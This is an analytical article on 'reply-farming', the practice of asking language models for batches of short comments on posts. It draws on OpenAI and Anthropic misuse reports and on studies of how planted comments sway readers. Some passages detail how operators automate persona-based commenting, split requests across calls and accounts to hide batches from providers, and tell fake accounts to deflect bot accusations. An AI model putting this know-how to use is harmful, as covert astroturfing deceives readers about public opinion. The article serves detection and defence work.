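# Asking AI for batches of short replies to trending posts: what the request reveals about intent

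## What is a reply-farming request?

In a reply-farming request, a user gives a language model (a program such as ChatGPT that writes text on instruction) someone else's public post or a trending topic and asks for many short reactions to it. The term covers any request of this form, whatever the motive. People who run covert propaganda make such requests, as do brand managers, campaign volunteers, researchers and people who just want more followers. The company that runs the model usually sees little beyond the request, so it has to work out what the replies are for largely from the wording.

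In an invented example, a user pastes a local news post reporting that the mayor has closed the high street to cars on Sundays, and adds: "Write 20 comments under 12 words, casual, all supporting the mayor. Make them sound like different people. One per line, no numbering." The request has seven parts.

| Part | In the example | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Source post | The news item about the high street | What the replies react to, and whose readers might see them |
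| Number | 20 | The size of the batch (the set of replies from one prompt) |
| Length limit | Under 12 words | Room for a reaction, hardly any for an argument |
| Tone | Casual | An ordinary commenter's register, as opposed to a press office's |
| Voices | "Like different people" | How many authors the replies appear to have |
| Stance | All supporting the mayor | The position the replies take on a person or issue |
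| Output format | One per line, no numbering | How easily a person or a program can copy out each reply separately |

Real requests often lack one or two of these. They nearly always leave out the most important information, which is where the replies will go and under how many names. A teacher who wants to print twenty replies for a lesson on spotting fake comments could type the same request as somebody who plans to post one from each of twenty accounts.

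OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) describes a real case similar to this example. The company banned accounts that were connected to a marketing firm in the Philippines and had asked ChatGPT for bulk political comments of up to about ten words each.

Covert comments can be much longer than the replies in these requests. *How Far Did They Go?*, a 2026 analysis of a discontinued field experiment in which AI agents with made-up identities joined debates on a live forum, puts the agents' median comment at 226 words. That is enough room to try to win an argument. A twelve-word reply is mostly too short for that, so whatever effect it has must come largely from appearing in the thread alongside other replies like it.

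### Why operators favour replies

A new account has no readers, and building a following takes months of plausible activity. Its owner can reach readers without a following by replying to a post that already has an audience, because the reply appears beneath it.

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online propaganda, explained this logic in *Digital occupation*, a joint study with its partner OpenMinds. The study covers 3,634 automated accounts that left pro-Russian comments on Telegram channels, many of them channels for people in the occupied parts of Ukraine. Telegram is a messaging app without a home feed, so users rarely come across channels they don't already follow. The accounts got around this by commenting where people were already talking. They needed no following and not much of an identity. Few had a profile photo, and many had a random string of letters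 for a username.

Losing such accounts also matters much less than losing an influencer's channel with a hundred thousand subscribers. DFRLab found that 124 of the accounts went silent on 3 September 2024, and that 159 new ones were active by 6 September.

Most comment sections contain few comments. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, the economists Donati and Song (2026) advertised 150 posts about racial justice to roughly 135,000 Facebook users to see who would comment. Only 0.8 per cent of users in liberal areas and 1.3 per cent in conservative areas did, and the campaign drew about 1,500 direct comments, or ten per post. The invented batch of twenty would outnumber the real comments on such a post two to one. In the same researchers' survey of US adults, 86 per cent said they read comments at least sometimes, so someone who wants to look like many people has few real commenters to outnumber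 and many readers to reach.

None of this guarantees success. Most of the Philippine comments that OpenAI traced received no likes, replies or shares at all. (People can of course read a comment without reacting to it, so that figure leaves open how many saw them.)

### Where the deception lies

Two replies from the invented batch might be "About time someone stood up for pedestrians" and "Good on the mayor, keep going." A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, and a filter for insults or threats would let every reply through. Many real residents may hold these views, and so may the person who ordered the batch. An operator can include a false reply, such as "Took my kids down there Sunday, loved it" from an account whose owner has no kids, but the batch works without such replies.

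The number of replies misleads readers, who see twenty names and assume that twenty residents each made up their own mind. This is usually a sensible way to read a comment section. Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues point out in *Science by social media* (2019) that larger groups of independent people give more reliable information than small ones, so it is rational to be swayed more by a bigger majority. But if one person ordered all twenty replies, they are not independent, and together they are about as much evidence of what the town thinks as one reply. The same twenty replies would not fool anyone if they were posted from a single account called Friends of the Mayor.

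Nobody can find the deception by reading replies one at a time, however carefully, because it is a property of the whole set and of the accounts behind it.

### The vocabulary

Suppose the twenty-account version of the story is true. The person or team who makes the requests and controls the accounts is the *operator*. Each account is a *sockpuppet*, an account that someone covertly runs under a false identity, often along with others. The character the account presents (Denise, 54, a retired nurse who lives by the station) is its *persona*. A persona can be elaborate or, as on Telegram, minimal.

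*Astroturfing* means making organised activity look like the spontaneous views of many independent people. The word comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and plays on "grassroots". An *influence operation* is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it or what they want. The two overlap heavily, but astroturfing is a technique that an influence operation may or may not use. An operation might instead run a fake news site and never post a comment.

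The boundaries are unclear. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity*, place astroturfing on a continuum between authentic and inauthentic publics, and note that organisations may be sincere or insincere in what they publish. That seems right. A party member who pastes a slogan from head office into a comment box is a real person expressing a real opinion in borrowed words. Most people would not call that fake unless head office also supplied the people posting the comments.

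*Engagement farming*, by contrast, means posting mainly to collect views, followers or payments, whatever the opinion expressed. An engagement farmer might want twenty replies in favour of the mayor today and twenty against tomorrow, or twenty about a pop star who is trending. These requests can look just like an operator's.

The *provider*, the company that runs the language model, can see the requests. The *platform*, the social network where the replies are posted, can see accounts and posts but usually not the requests.

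### Do planted replies change what readers think?

The harm of reply-farming depends largely on whether comments affect the people who read them. Several experiments bear on this, and they separate what readers think *other people* believe from what readers believe themselves, two outcomes that people tend to confuse.

The experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues comes closest to the invented batch. The researchers wrote two blog posts, one accepting that human emissions are warming the planet and one rejecting it. For each post they prepared two threads of ten civil comments from ten fictitious identities, with every comment accepting the science in one thread and rejecting it in the other. Each participant read one of the four combinations of post and thread, and the analysis covered 393 US adults.

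Readers then estimated how many out of every 100 readers supported the post's argument. The average guess was about 64 when the comments agreed with the post and about 48 when they disagreed. Comments from ten invented people therefore shifted the estimate by about 16 points, and the effect was equally strong for the scientific post and the contrarian one. Readers' own support for the post shifted less, from about 3.1 on a five-point scale with hostile comments to about 3.45 with friendly ones. When asked whether other people's comments affected their opinion of a blog post, participants answered almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, whichever thread they had read.

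The comments had no detectable overall effect on attitudes to climate change itself. Under the scientific post, acceptance of human-caused warming averaged 3.41 with supportive comments and 3.40 with hostile ones. There was an effect among the 183 participants who had spent a plausible amount of time reading the thread. Lewandowsky and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which comments shift the perceived consensus, which then shifts attitudes, and found a small indirect effect along that path. The evidence for the second step is weaker because the researchers could randomly assign the comments but not people's sense of the consensus. Someone who already accepts climate science may simply assume that other readers do too.

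Other work points more towards real persuasion. *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation* (Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,353 people saw pro-Russian astroturfing comments across three issues. The comments changed people's opinions and made people less certain of their views. The researchers also tested "inoculation", which means warning people or rebutting the arguments before exposure. Of three versions, only the one that rebutted the comments' specific arguments helped, and its protection soon wore off. A companion paper by Zerback and Töpfl, *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions*, reports that a few such comments are enough to bias readers' perception of public opinion.

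In the largest and most recent test, Donati and Song showed the same racial justice posts to about 1.05 million new Facebook users. The posts appeared with no comments, two supportive ones, two opposing ones, or one of each, all taken from real comments on their first campaign. Opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by 43 per cent, from a base of 0.020 per cent of users, which is about nine extra people in every 100,000. They also raised clicks through to the organisation's website by 15 per cent. Supportive comments barely changed either measure. Surprisingly, most of the extra reactions under the opposing comments were friendly to the post, perhaps because the criticism prompted its supporters to defend it.

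Facebook's figures don't measure what people believed after reading the comments, so the pair also ran a survey experiment. *Social Media Comments*, an April 2026 draft, reports that 3,868 people each saw three posts, with two supportive comments, two opposing comments or none on each. Opposing comments moved attitudes away from the organisation's position by about 0.13 standard deviations, a small shift. In the later version of the paper, they also cut donations to the organisation by 7.2 per cent. Supportive comments again had no clear effect. Among Democrats, opposing comments also made progressive views seem rarer, which fits the idea that readers use comments to gauge public opinion. The comments came from real users, so the study didn't test whether forged comments work equally well. Competent forgeries presumably would, since readers can't tell the difference.

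This asymmetry matters for the mayor's twenty admirers because a comment is "supportive" or "opposing" only in relation to the post above it. Under a glowing article about the car-free Sundays, the batch would repeat what readers had just read, and Donati and Song's results suggest it would change little. Under an article attacking the mayor, the same twenty replies would be opposing comments, the kind that swayed people in their study.

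*Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) also reports a null result, from outside the laboratory. It compares users who had interacted with bots in arguments about the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion with similar users who had not. Among those who had, 9 per cent drifted towards neutrality and 7 per cent changed sides completely, compared with 10 and 6 per cent of the others. The exposed users did become more negative in tone, most of all those who had started out neutral. Exposure to the bots was not random, so hidden differences between the groups could mask an effect or mimic one.

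The evidence is fairly good that a handful of one-sided comments changes what readers think other people believe. The evidence that readers change their own minds is weaker and more mixed, and where they do, the shifts are small. That may not matter to an operator, who still gains something if people who disagree conclude that they are alone and keep quiet. DFRLab describes the Telegram campaign as an effort to create the appearance of local consensus, a tactic that the researcher Samuel Woolley calls "manufacturing consensus". The campaign's accounts left isolated comments and did not argue with anybody.

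### What counts as evidence of intent

The harm is plausible, but the wording of a request leaves open whether anyone intends it. Each part of the request might still make that intent more or less likely. A feature is evidence of intent only to the extent that it is more common among operators than among honest users. An operator would want twenty casual replies, but so would a social media manager, so that feature doesn't help the provider distinguish between them.

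The usual measure of this is the *likelihood ratio*:

LR = P(feature | operator) ÷ P(feature | honest user)

The top line is the share of operators' requests that have the feature, and the bottom line is the share of honest requests that have it. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the requester is an operator, a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. Every reply-farming request, by definition, supplies a post or topic and asks for many replies, so the presence of those two parts in the example has a ratio of exactly 1. Only their details (which post, how many replies) could be evidence.

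Engagement farmers may harm the platform, but most are not secretly trying to sway political opinion, so they belong in the comparison group with honest users. Leaving them out would make every feature they share with operators look more incriminating than it is.

The ratio also needs something to act on. The *base rate* is the share of all requests of a given kind that come from covert operations, before anyone considers a further feature. In terms of odds (operators' requests divided by all the others), the two combine by multiplication:

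odds after seeing the feature = odds from the base rate × LR

If reply-farming operators send only a tiny share of such requests, an honest explanation can still be more likely even when a request has a strongly suspicious feature. That share is hard to estimate because the AI provider has the prompts, while the platform has the accounts needed to identify who was behind them.

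## What have exposed operators asked chatbots to write?

Providers can sometimes get around this split. When a provider suspects an account, its investigators can read what the user typed and search social media for the same words. OpenAI has published such cases since 2024. Several involve requests for batches of short comments, and for four of those OpenAI describes in fair detail what people asked ChatGPT to write.

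### High Five

The Philippine campaign most resembles the invented request about the mayor. Its users gave ChatGPT social media posts about Philippine politics, especially posts involving President Bongbong Marcos, and asked it to suggest themes for replies. They then asked for short comments in bulk on each theme, in English or Taglish (a mix of Tagalog and English). Working theme by theme probably kept the comments from all making the same point.

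On TikTok, the operation posted the same videos with different captions on five of its own channels, and dozens of other accounts posted the comments beneath them. On Facebook, accounts posted the comments under news reports from mainstream outlets with no apparent connection to the campaign, such as the broadcaster ABS-CBN. Most comments praised Marcos or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte. Some called her "Princess Fiona", possibly after the *Shrek* films.

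The users wrote in their prompts that they wanted to inundate the Facebook comment sections. That is much stronger evidence of intent than a ten-word limit, because few honest users need to flood a news outlet's page with comments. They also had ChatGPT write sales pitches for the operation and statistics about it, probably for a current client and future ones. A smaller share of their requests were for ordinary marketing copy. OpenAI considers this mixture typical of a PR firm with several clients, so anyone who sampled only a few requests from these accounts might have seen nothing odd.

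The operation posted thousands of comments, but none that OpenAI found drew as many as ten likes, replies or shares. The company judged the flooding partly successful at best. The TikTok half looks especially weak, since friendly comments under a friendly video changed almost nothing in Donati and Song's experiments.

The marketing firm, Comm&Sense, had not answered a request for comment when Inquirer's *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive* was published. Duterte said that other companies were running similar attacks on her ahead of the 2028 election, according to Manila Bulletin's *VP Sara slams anti-Duterte campaign using artificial intelligence* (2025). OpenAI's case study has no evidence for or against her claim.

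### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI put High Five in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation's material travels. Ben Nimmo, who now leads threat investigations at OpenAI, devised the scale before the current chatbots existed. Nimmo (2020) explained in *The Breakout Scale* that outsiders rarely know what an operation was trying to achieve and can't poll its audience before and after. But they can see where the operators first planted a message and whether real people then carried it somewhere new, which Nimmo calls a breakout.

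| Category | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The message stays on one platform, in the community where the operators planted it |
| 2 | It reaches new communities on one platform, or the operators plant it on several platforms and it spreads on none |
| 3 | It reaches new communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media pick it up |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it |
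| 6 | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

Volume alone doesn't raise an operation's rating. In 2017 a Polish astroturfing network produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes, accusing protesters of astroturfing. Activity fell to zero within a couple of hours, and Nimmo rates the operation Category 1. But one careless journalist can raise an operation to Category 4. This happened to Russia's Internet Research Agency in January 2017, when the *Los Angeles Times* embedded tweets from two of the agency's fake American accounts in a story about Starbucks and refugees.

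The scale measures spread, which Nimmo says is not the same as a change of opinion. This distinction matters more for comments than for most other material, because a comment under a popular post can reach readers without anyone passing it on. The comments in the experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues had their effect without being shared. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the related criticism that the scale suits operations meant to go viral but fits poorly where an operation can succeed without wide exposure or engagement. A low rating for a commenting campaign means that nobody is known to have spread the comments further, but it doesn't measure what people who scrolled past them concluded.

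### Tech and Tariffs

In June 2026 OpenAI described two campaigns that probably originated in China. In both, the users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and reached ChatGPT through VPNs, because OpenAI does not offer it there.

The users in OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) wanted English comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. They asked for the cartoons to show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. They also requested large batches of short comments in Chinese on other subjects, some criticising the United States and Israel, some repeating antisemitic claims and some harassing Chinese dissidents. The users often said how many comments they wanted, set a short character limit and asked for a colloquial tone. Together with the fixed stance, these are four of the seven parts of the invented request.

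All four parts would look normal in a request from a marketing department, but the users revealed their intent elsewhere. One told ChatGPT to write material that would benefit China and described the social media accounts behind the work as a "water army" (水军), a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with criticism or trolling. A researcher might use the term for other people's accounts, but this user was describing accounts they operated themselves.

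Other requests from the same cluster looked like office work for a security agency. The users had ChatGPT edit work reports and sought risk assessments of public opinion about protests, petitioners and incidents involving the police. They also asked it to design a system to monitor "key persons" online. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI could not establish which institution, if any, employed the users.

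Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the English comments and cartoons. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI rated the campaign Category 1.

OpenAI doesn't report that these users pasted in posts for the model to answer. Some of the "comments" may have appeared as standalone posts, in which case the requests are similar to reply-farming requests but not clear examples of them.

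### Data Center Bandwagon

Users in the other Chinese campaign asked for comic strips based on a regional newspaper's reporting about capacity auctions, in which a power grid operator pays suppliers to be available when demand peaks. They told ChatGPT to write accompanying comments that focused on rising auction prices, blamed data centres and AI, and argued that ordinary households ended up paying. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the comments and images with links to genuine news stories. According to OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), the users were likely a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

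The operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds. In another part of the work, they posed as Chinese immigrants, students, mothers, clerks and investors living in the United States, and asked for messages to a YouTuber urging that a former Chinese police officer who lived in America speak about the failures of US policy.

The users asked ChatGPT for short comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", to aim at his team's X account. The models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him, but they did write the comments about electricity bills for the same covert team. The obvious difference is that only one request asked for abuse, so a safeguard that reacts to abusive wording will miss polite astroturfing.

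The polite comments weren't clearly false. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to turn Americans against data centers* points to Bloomberg's finding that electricity prices had risen by up to 267 per cent near data centres. It adds that a sceptic would expect an AI company to enjoy portraying opposition to data centres as a Chinese plot.

The suspicion is fair, but OpenAI did not claim that the campaign started the debate over data centres. Nimmo told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that OpenAI had seen no sign of the campaign succeeding (KERA News, *The theory taking the rich by storm*, 2026). A Gallup poll had just found that 71 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a large data centre in Utah, went much further than OpenAI and accused a local nonprofit and a consultancy of working against the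 project for the Chinese government. KERA News found that this and several similar accusations lacked evidence. Exposing a small foreign campaign can make it easier to smear the much larger number of people who sincerely hold the same view.

The users also uploaded a report to ChatGPT on how to set up accounts that would evade platforms' detection systems. Another report set out plans for believable everyday personas and backup accounts. The users had the model do clerical work too, such as pulling usernames out of text and formatting data for worksheets.

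OpenAI did not give this campaign its own Breakout rating. Its full report on both campaigns, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), found no evidence of meaningful breakout. By Nimmo's definitions, that puts this campaign in Category 1 if the team posted only on X, or Category 2 if it really posted on several platforms. The Chinese Embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the research and rejected what it called groundless attacks, according to HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026).

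### Trolling Stone

In the fourth case, a scattered group of ChatGPT users defended Konstantin Rudnev after Argentina arrested him. Press reports described him as a Russian cult leader. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) places parts of the activity in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and links the Pakistani part to someone working for hire.

Some users had ChatGPT write short general news items or translate articles about the Rudnev case from Russian into Argentinian Spanish. They published many of these on Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. Other users in the group then asked for comments about the articles, which various accounts posted underneath, on Facebook and on sites such as YouTube and Medium. Most of the comments were therefore replies to articles the operation itself had posted. To an unsuspecting reader, they would have looked like local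 people discussing a local news story.

Operators sometimes used different ChatGPT accounts to write the comments under a single post. This makes it harder to judge intent from the size of a batch, because each account's requests would show only part of the thread.

The exception was a quarrel with *Rolling Stone*, whose Argentine edition had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru". The operation's accounts responded by posting comments that accused it of bad journalism under the magazine's Facebook and Instagram posts about music. In November 2025, two of these comments appeared under a post about the cover artist, Santiago Motorizado, and another user replied "eh????" to one of them.

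That bafflement shows the drawback of using another post's audience. Readers of the music posts had come to talk about a musician, so a complaint about Rudnev stood out. If the users had pasted in the music post and asked for comments that fitted it, the replies might have looked more natural but helped Rudnev less.

The operation's daily posting quota best reveals its method, and it came from outside the comment requests. The user in Pakistan had received instructions for running the operation and asked ChatGPT to help carry them out. The instructions set a quota of 20 posts a day for each fake account and required daily progress reports. At that rate, ten accounts would need 200 posts a day, or ten batches the size of the mayor's. A Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate further instructions into English, including details on daily volume and on making the fake accounts look convincing.

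Trolling Stone's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and a typical post got fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI still rated the operation at the low end of Category 4, higher than the other three cases, because regional news outlets in Argentina appear to have published some of its articles. Its comments did not contribute to the rating.

### Why articles outscore comments

The same pattern appeared within a single operation in October 2026. Iranian users invented seven journalists and had ChatGPT polish articles and emails pitching them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that the users also generated batches of political comments, which drew little engagement. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the social media work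 Category 2, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*. Since the same people did both with the same tool, differences in skill or budget are less likely to explain the gap.

WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that campaigns which placed stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those relying on fake social media accounts. That is plausible, because a news site brings readers and some credibility that a fake account lacks. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI judged that the popularity of the posting account mattered more to engagement than the use of AI. Posts from one batch in a Russian operation called Fish Food ranged from almost no views to tens of thousands.

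The ratings exaggerate the difference, though. An article on a regional news site counts as Category 4 even if hardly anyone opens it. A comment near the top of a national broadcaster's Facebook post might have far more readers and still count as Category 2, because nobody passed it on. Likes and shares, the other common measure, don't show how many people read something either, and they are easy to fake. OpenAI warned about such faking in the case of Sneer Review, an operation whose own accounts had written many of the comments under its posts.

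The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that providers' investigations have found little sign of people widely sharing material from AI-assisted operations, but it adds that systematic evidence on real-world manipulation is limited.

One likely reason operators keep ordering comments that achieve so little is that clients are paying contractors for activity, whether or not it persuades anyone. Trolling Stone's instructions called for daily updates, and the High Five users produced statistics for their pitches. Internal reports from the operations OpenAI exposed in October 2026 appeared to inflate their results through misleading calculations. Some of the Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for without having been involved, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

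### The four requests side by side

The table compares the four cases with the seven parts of the invented request and has an extra row for anything the users typed about their aims or methods. "Not reported" means that OpenAI doesn't mention the feature, though the users may still have asked for it.

| Feature | High Five | Tech and Tariffs | Data Center Bandwagon | Trolling Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
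| Source post | Political posts, analysed for themes | Not reported | News reporting on power prices | Articles, mostly the operation's own |
| Number | "Bulk", no figure given | Set quantities, no figures given | Not reported | "Batches", no figure given |
| Length limit | Typically up to ten words | Short character limits | "Short", no limit given | Not reported |
| Tone | Not reported | Colloquial | Not reported | Not reported |
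| Voices | Not reported in prompts; dozens of accounts posted | Not reported in prompts; several accounts posted | Americans and immigrants of many kinds | Not reported in prompts; a range of accounts posted |
| Stance | For Marcos, against Duterte | For China, against US policy | Against data centres | For Rudnev, against his critics |
| Output format | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported for comments | Not reported |
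| Stated aims or methods | Inundate comment sections | "Water army" | Report on evading detection | 20 posts a day per account |

Only a fixed stance and some statement of aims or methods appear in all four columns. An influence operation needs a stance, but the statements in the last row are more striking, because a careful operator would have no reason to type any of them into a chatbot. They also provided much of the evidence of the comments' purpose, and without them High Five's requests would look a lot like those of a keen campaign volunteer.

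### Only the caught appear in the record

These are operations that OpenAI caught, and users who describe their plans in a prompt are easier to catch, so operators may not usually be so open.

Suppose that 100 operators use a chatbot and that ten of them state a covert aim. The provider catches five of those ten, and only five of the other 90. Half of the published cases will then contain a stated aim, although only a tenth of operators ever typed one. In general:

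P(feature | caught operator) = P(feature | operator) × P(caught | operator with the feature) ÷ P(caught | operator)

In this example the last two terms multiply the true share by five (50 per cent divided by 10 per cent), so a likelihood ratio based on the published share would be five times too large. A stated aim would still be strong evidence, but its absence would seem much more reassuring than it should, since 90 of the 100 operators never stated one. The distortion should be smaller for a feature such as a casual tone, which hardly helps anyone to catch an operator.

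The published cases are also a selection from those that providers catch. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. An operator who asks for twenty comments a day about a local mayor may be too ordinary to include. According to CoinGape, OpenAI had studied only about 30 influence operations between early 2024 and October 2026, a small sample for generalizing about operators everywhere.

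The sample misses operators who run AI models on their own computers, because OpenAI can't read their prompts. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit reports that described large covert campaigns relying on locally run models, especially Chinese ones. The operators who still send such requests to ChatGPT may be less cautious than those who don't, or may find it more useful.

OpenAI mostly paraphrases the requests, which makes them harder to interpret. "Specific bulk quantities" could mean 10 comments or 500, and "often" could describe most of a user's prompts or a memorable few. The case studies also contain very little about instructions to sound like different people, an important feature of the invented request, and a reader can't tell whether the operators or the investigators left them out. OpenAI has some reason to paraphrase. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025)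 says that the company focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions with a model. Publishing exact prompts could also teach other operators what to avoid.

Even a complete set of operators' prompts would supply only the numerator of the likelihood ratio. The denominator requires a count of how often honest users ask for the same things, which companies have no reason to include in threat reports. Goldstein and DiResta (2024) argue in *Propagandists are using AI too* that companies should routinely share data alongside their reports. For reply-farming, the most useful data would be a sample of ordinary requests for batches of comments, with the same features counted in the same way as in operators' prompts.

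## How does the request work when software makes it automatically?

In the cases OpenAI described, people seem to have typed most of their requests into ChatGPT themselves. A program can instead send requests through the provider's API (application programming interface), which lets software use a model without anyone opening a chat window.

A person asks for twenty replies at once because typing twenty separate requests is tedious. A program can repeat a request thousands of times with no extra effort, so it can ask for one reply at a time, and the batch then doesn't appear in any single prompt.

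### One reply from start to finish

Suppose the operator of the twenty fake accounts that praise the mayor switches to software. One of the accounts is Denise, the invented retired nurse. No published report documents every step of such a system, but several describe parts of one.

The program first collects posts that the accounts might answer, such as any new post from the local paper. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a study for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, describes automated systems that find posts by influencers and follow trending discussions. This part of the study relies on Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts. Cyabra analysed the accounts' public behaviour, so its description of the software that runs them is partly inference.

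Next, the program judges whether each post is relevant. A list of keywords (the mayor's name, "high street") may be enough for this, or the program can ask a language model. It then chooses what Denise should do about the post. In the main case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the operator had Claude choose whether to like, share, comment on or ignore a post.

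To have Denise comment, the program builds a prompt from the post, her persona and standing instructions, such as a length limit and the position to take. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested a simple version of this. Each of eight personas had an ideology, a communication style, a tone, an instruction on stance (such as to agree or be sceptical), an age and a gender. The software paired every persona with 180 opening posts from a Reddit debating forum and prompted language models for replies of about 300 characters.

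The research system in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) uses much more background. A model first uses a user's past messages to describe that user, including the languages they write in and the topics they feel positive or negative about. The program also retrieves similar threads to give the model examples of how the user typically responds.

Finally, the model returns a reply and the program posts it from Denise's account. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues showed that commercial tools can run without supervision after the initial set-up. They stored descriptions of the posts they wanted in a Google spreadsheet. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the text, other software made the pictures, and an off-the-shelf automation service published the results from fake accounts on seven platforms. But the test produced standalone posts, so the system never had to find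 someone else's post or determine whether to answer it.

### What the provider sees

The table assumes that the operator uses a model hosted by a provider. At most steps, the provider sees either nothing or one small piece of the process.

| Step | What the software does | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Gathers new posts | Nothing |
| Judge relevance | Checks keywords or asks a model | Nothing, or one post and a question about it |
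| Choose an action | Applies a rule or asks a model | Nothing, or one post, one persona and a list of actions |
| Assemble the prompt | Joins post, persona and instructions | Nothing until the program sends the prompt |
| Generate the text | Asks a model for a reply | One post, one set of instructions and one reply |
| Publish | Posts the reply from an account | Nothing |

Of the invented request's seven parts, the call that generates the text can keep the source post, length limit, tone and stance. The number of replies falls to one, so there is no list to format. The instruction to sound like different people disappears because each persona has its own call. Strictly speaking, such a call isn't a reply-farming request. A provider that looked only at Denise's call would see a request for a short, friendly comment about car-free Sundays in the voice of a retired nurse.

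The call that chooses an action reveals more about intent. People who write their own comments have already decided to comment, so few of them would ask a model whether a fictional resident should like, share, comment on or ignore a news item. A researcher simulating a social network might ask this, however, and an operator can avoid the call by using a simple rule, such as having Denise comment on every fifth post about the mayor.

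The batch still exists in the customer's history. If the provider compared a week of the customer's calls, it might find the same instructions thousands of times with different posts and personas. Anthropic's investigators used methods of this kind to summarise large numbers of conversations and look for patterns across them. The company combined these methods with classifiers, which are programs that check individual requests and responses for signs of harm.

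Operators can make this harder by spreading the calls over several accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic described a person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts while running a program that generated fake news. The program still requested content in batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts, so automation doesn't always remove the batch from the prompt.

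Some operators also store their instructions in files that the model reads at the start of each session. In an operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the same file described the mission in hundreds of sessions. This saves the operator some typing, but it probably makes the sessions easier to connect to one another.

The provider may also see the operator building the system. The operators of a commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make dashboards for managing about a thousand fake accounts on X. A request for such software is much stronger evidence of intent than a cheerful remark about pedestrians.

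Anthropic says that it can no longer see an operation once the operation goes live, but the platform can then see when and how fast each account posts. In a pro-Trump network that The Insider covered, a quarter of the posts appeared at more than 200 words per minute, too fast for a human typist.

### When there is no provider

If the operator runs the model on their own computers, no provider sees any of these steps. Olejnik generated 11,520 replies with four small models on ordinary consumer hardware. Half answered the opening post, and half answered a comment that had changed the original poster's mind. The choice of persona affected the replies more than the model did. When the models answered a counter-argument, their replies followed the assigned ideology more strongly and were more extreme.

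These results are weaker evidence of a working propaganda machine than the paper's title suggests. A version of one of the four language models being tested did all the scoring, and no humans judged whether the replies were convincing or seemed to be written by real people. But the experiment shows that a small model can keep to an assigned stance over thousands of replies without a provider's help. Olejnik suggests that defenders could exploit this consistency, because an account that sounds the same in every context may be automated.

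Olejnik also argued that covert operators had good reason to avoid hosted models, since a provider could discover their aims and cut them off. Many have used hosted models anyway. Anthropic's later cases include employees of Russian state media and the Emirati operation, all using Claude.

### An influence operation for hire

The operation in Anthropic's 2025 report was apparently a business. It ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook and promoted different political messages for clients in several countries, all outside the United States. Anthropic identified at least four campaigns, according to The Hacker News (2025), which quotes the full report. Some of the messages promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others supported Albanian political figures, or politicians and development projects in Kenya. Anthropic thought the messages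 were consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm who had paid for them.

The operator kept the personas in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that a program can look up or change individually. The system tracked each persona's attributes, its past engagement and the themes it was supposed to promote. When software asks for one reply at a time, the model has no access to earlier calls unless the software supplies the relevant history. Without a record, Denise could be a retired nurse in one reply and a plumber in another.

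In this system, Claude chose the accounts' actions, wrote replies in each persona's voice and language, wrote prompts for image generators, and evaluated the resulting pictures. The option to ignore a post may have been as useful as the comments, because an account that responds to every political post it encounters looks automated.

The operator also told the accounts to respond with humour and sarcasm when people accused them of being bots. This instruction is strong evidence of an intent to deceive, because an openly automated account could just confirm that it was a bot.

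According to Anthropic, the fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral. The operator seemed to prefer a lasting presence and moderate opinions to sudden popularity. The engagement figure counts what the fake accounts did, presumably including liking strangers' posts. It doesn't show how many people answered or even noticed.

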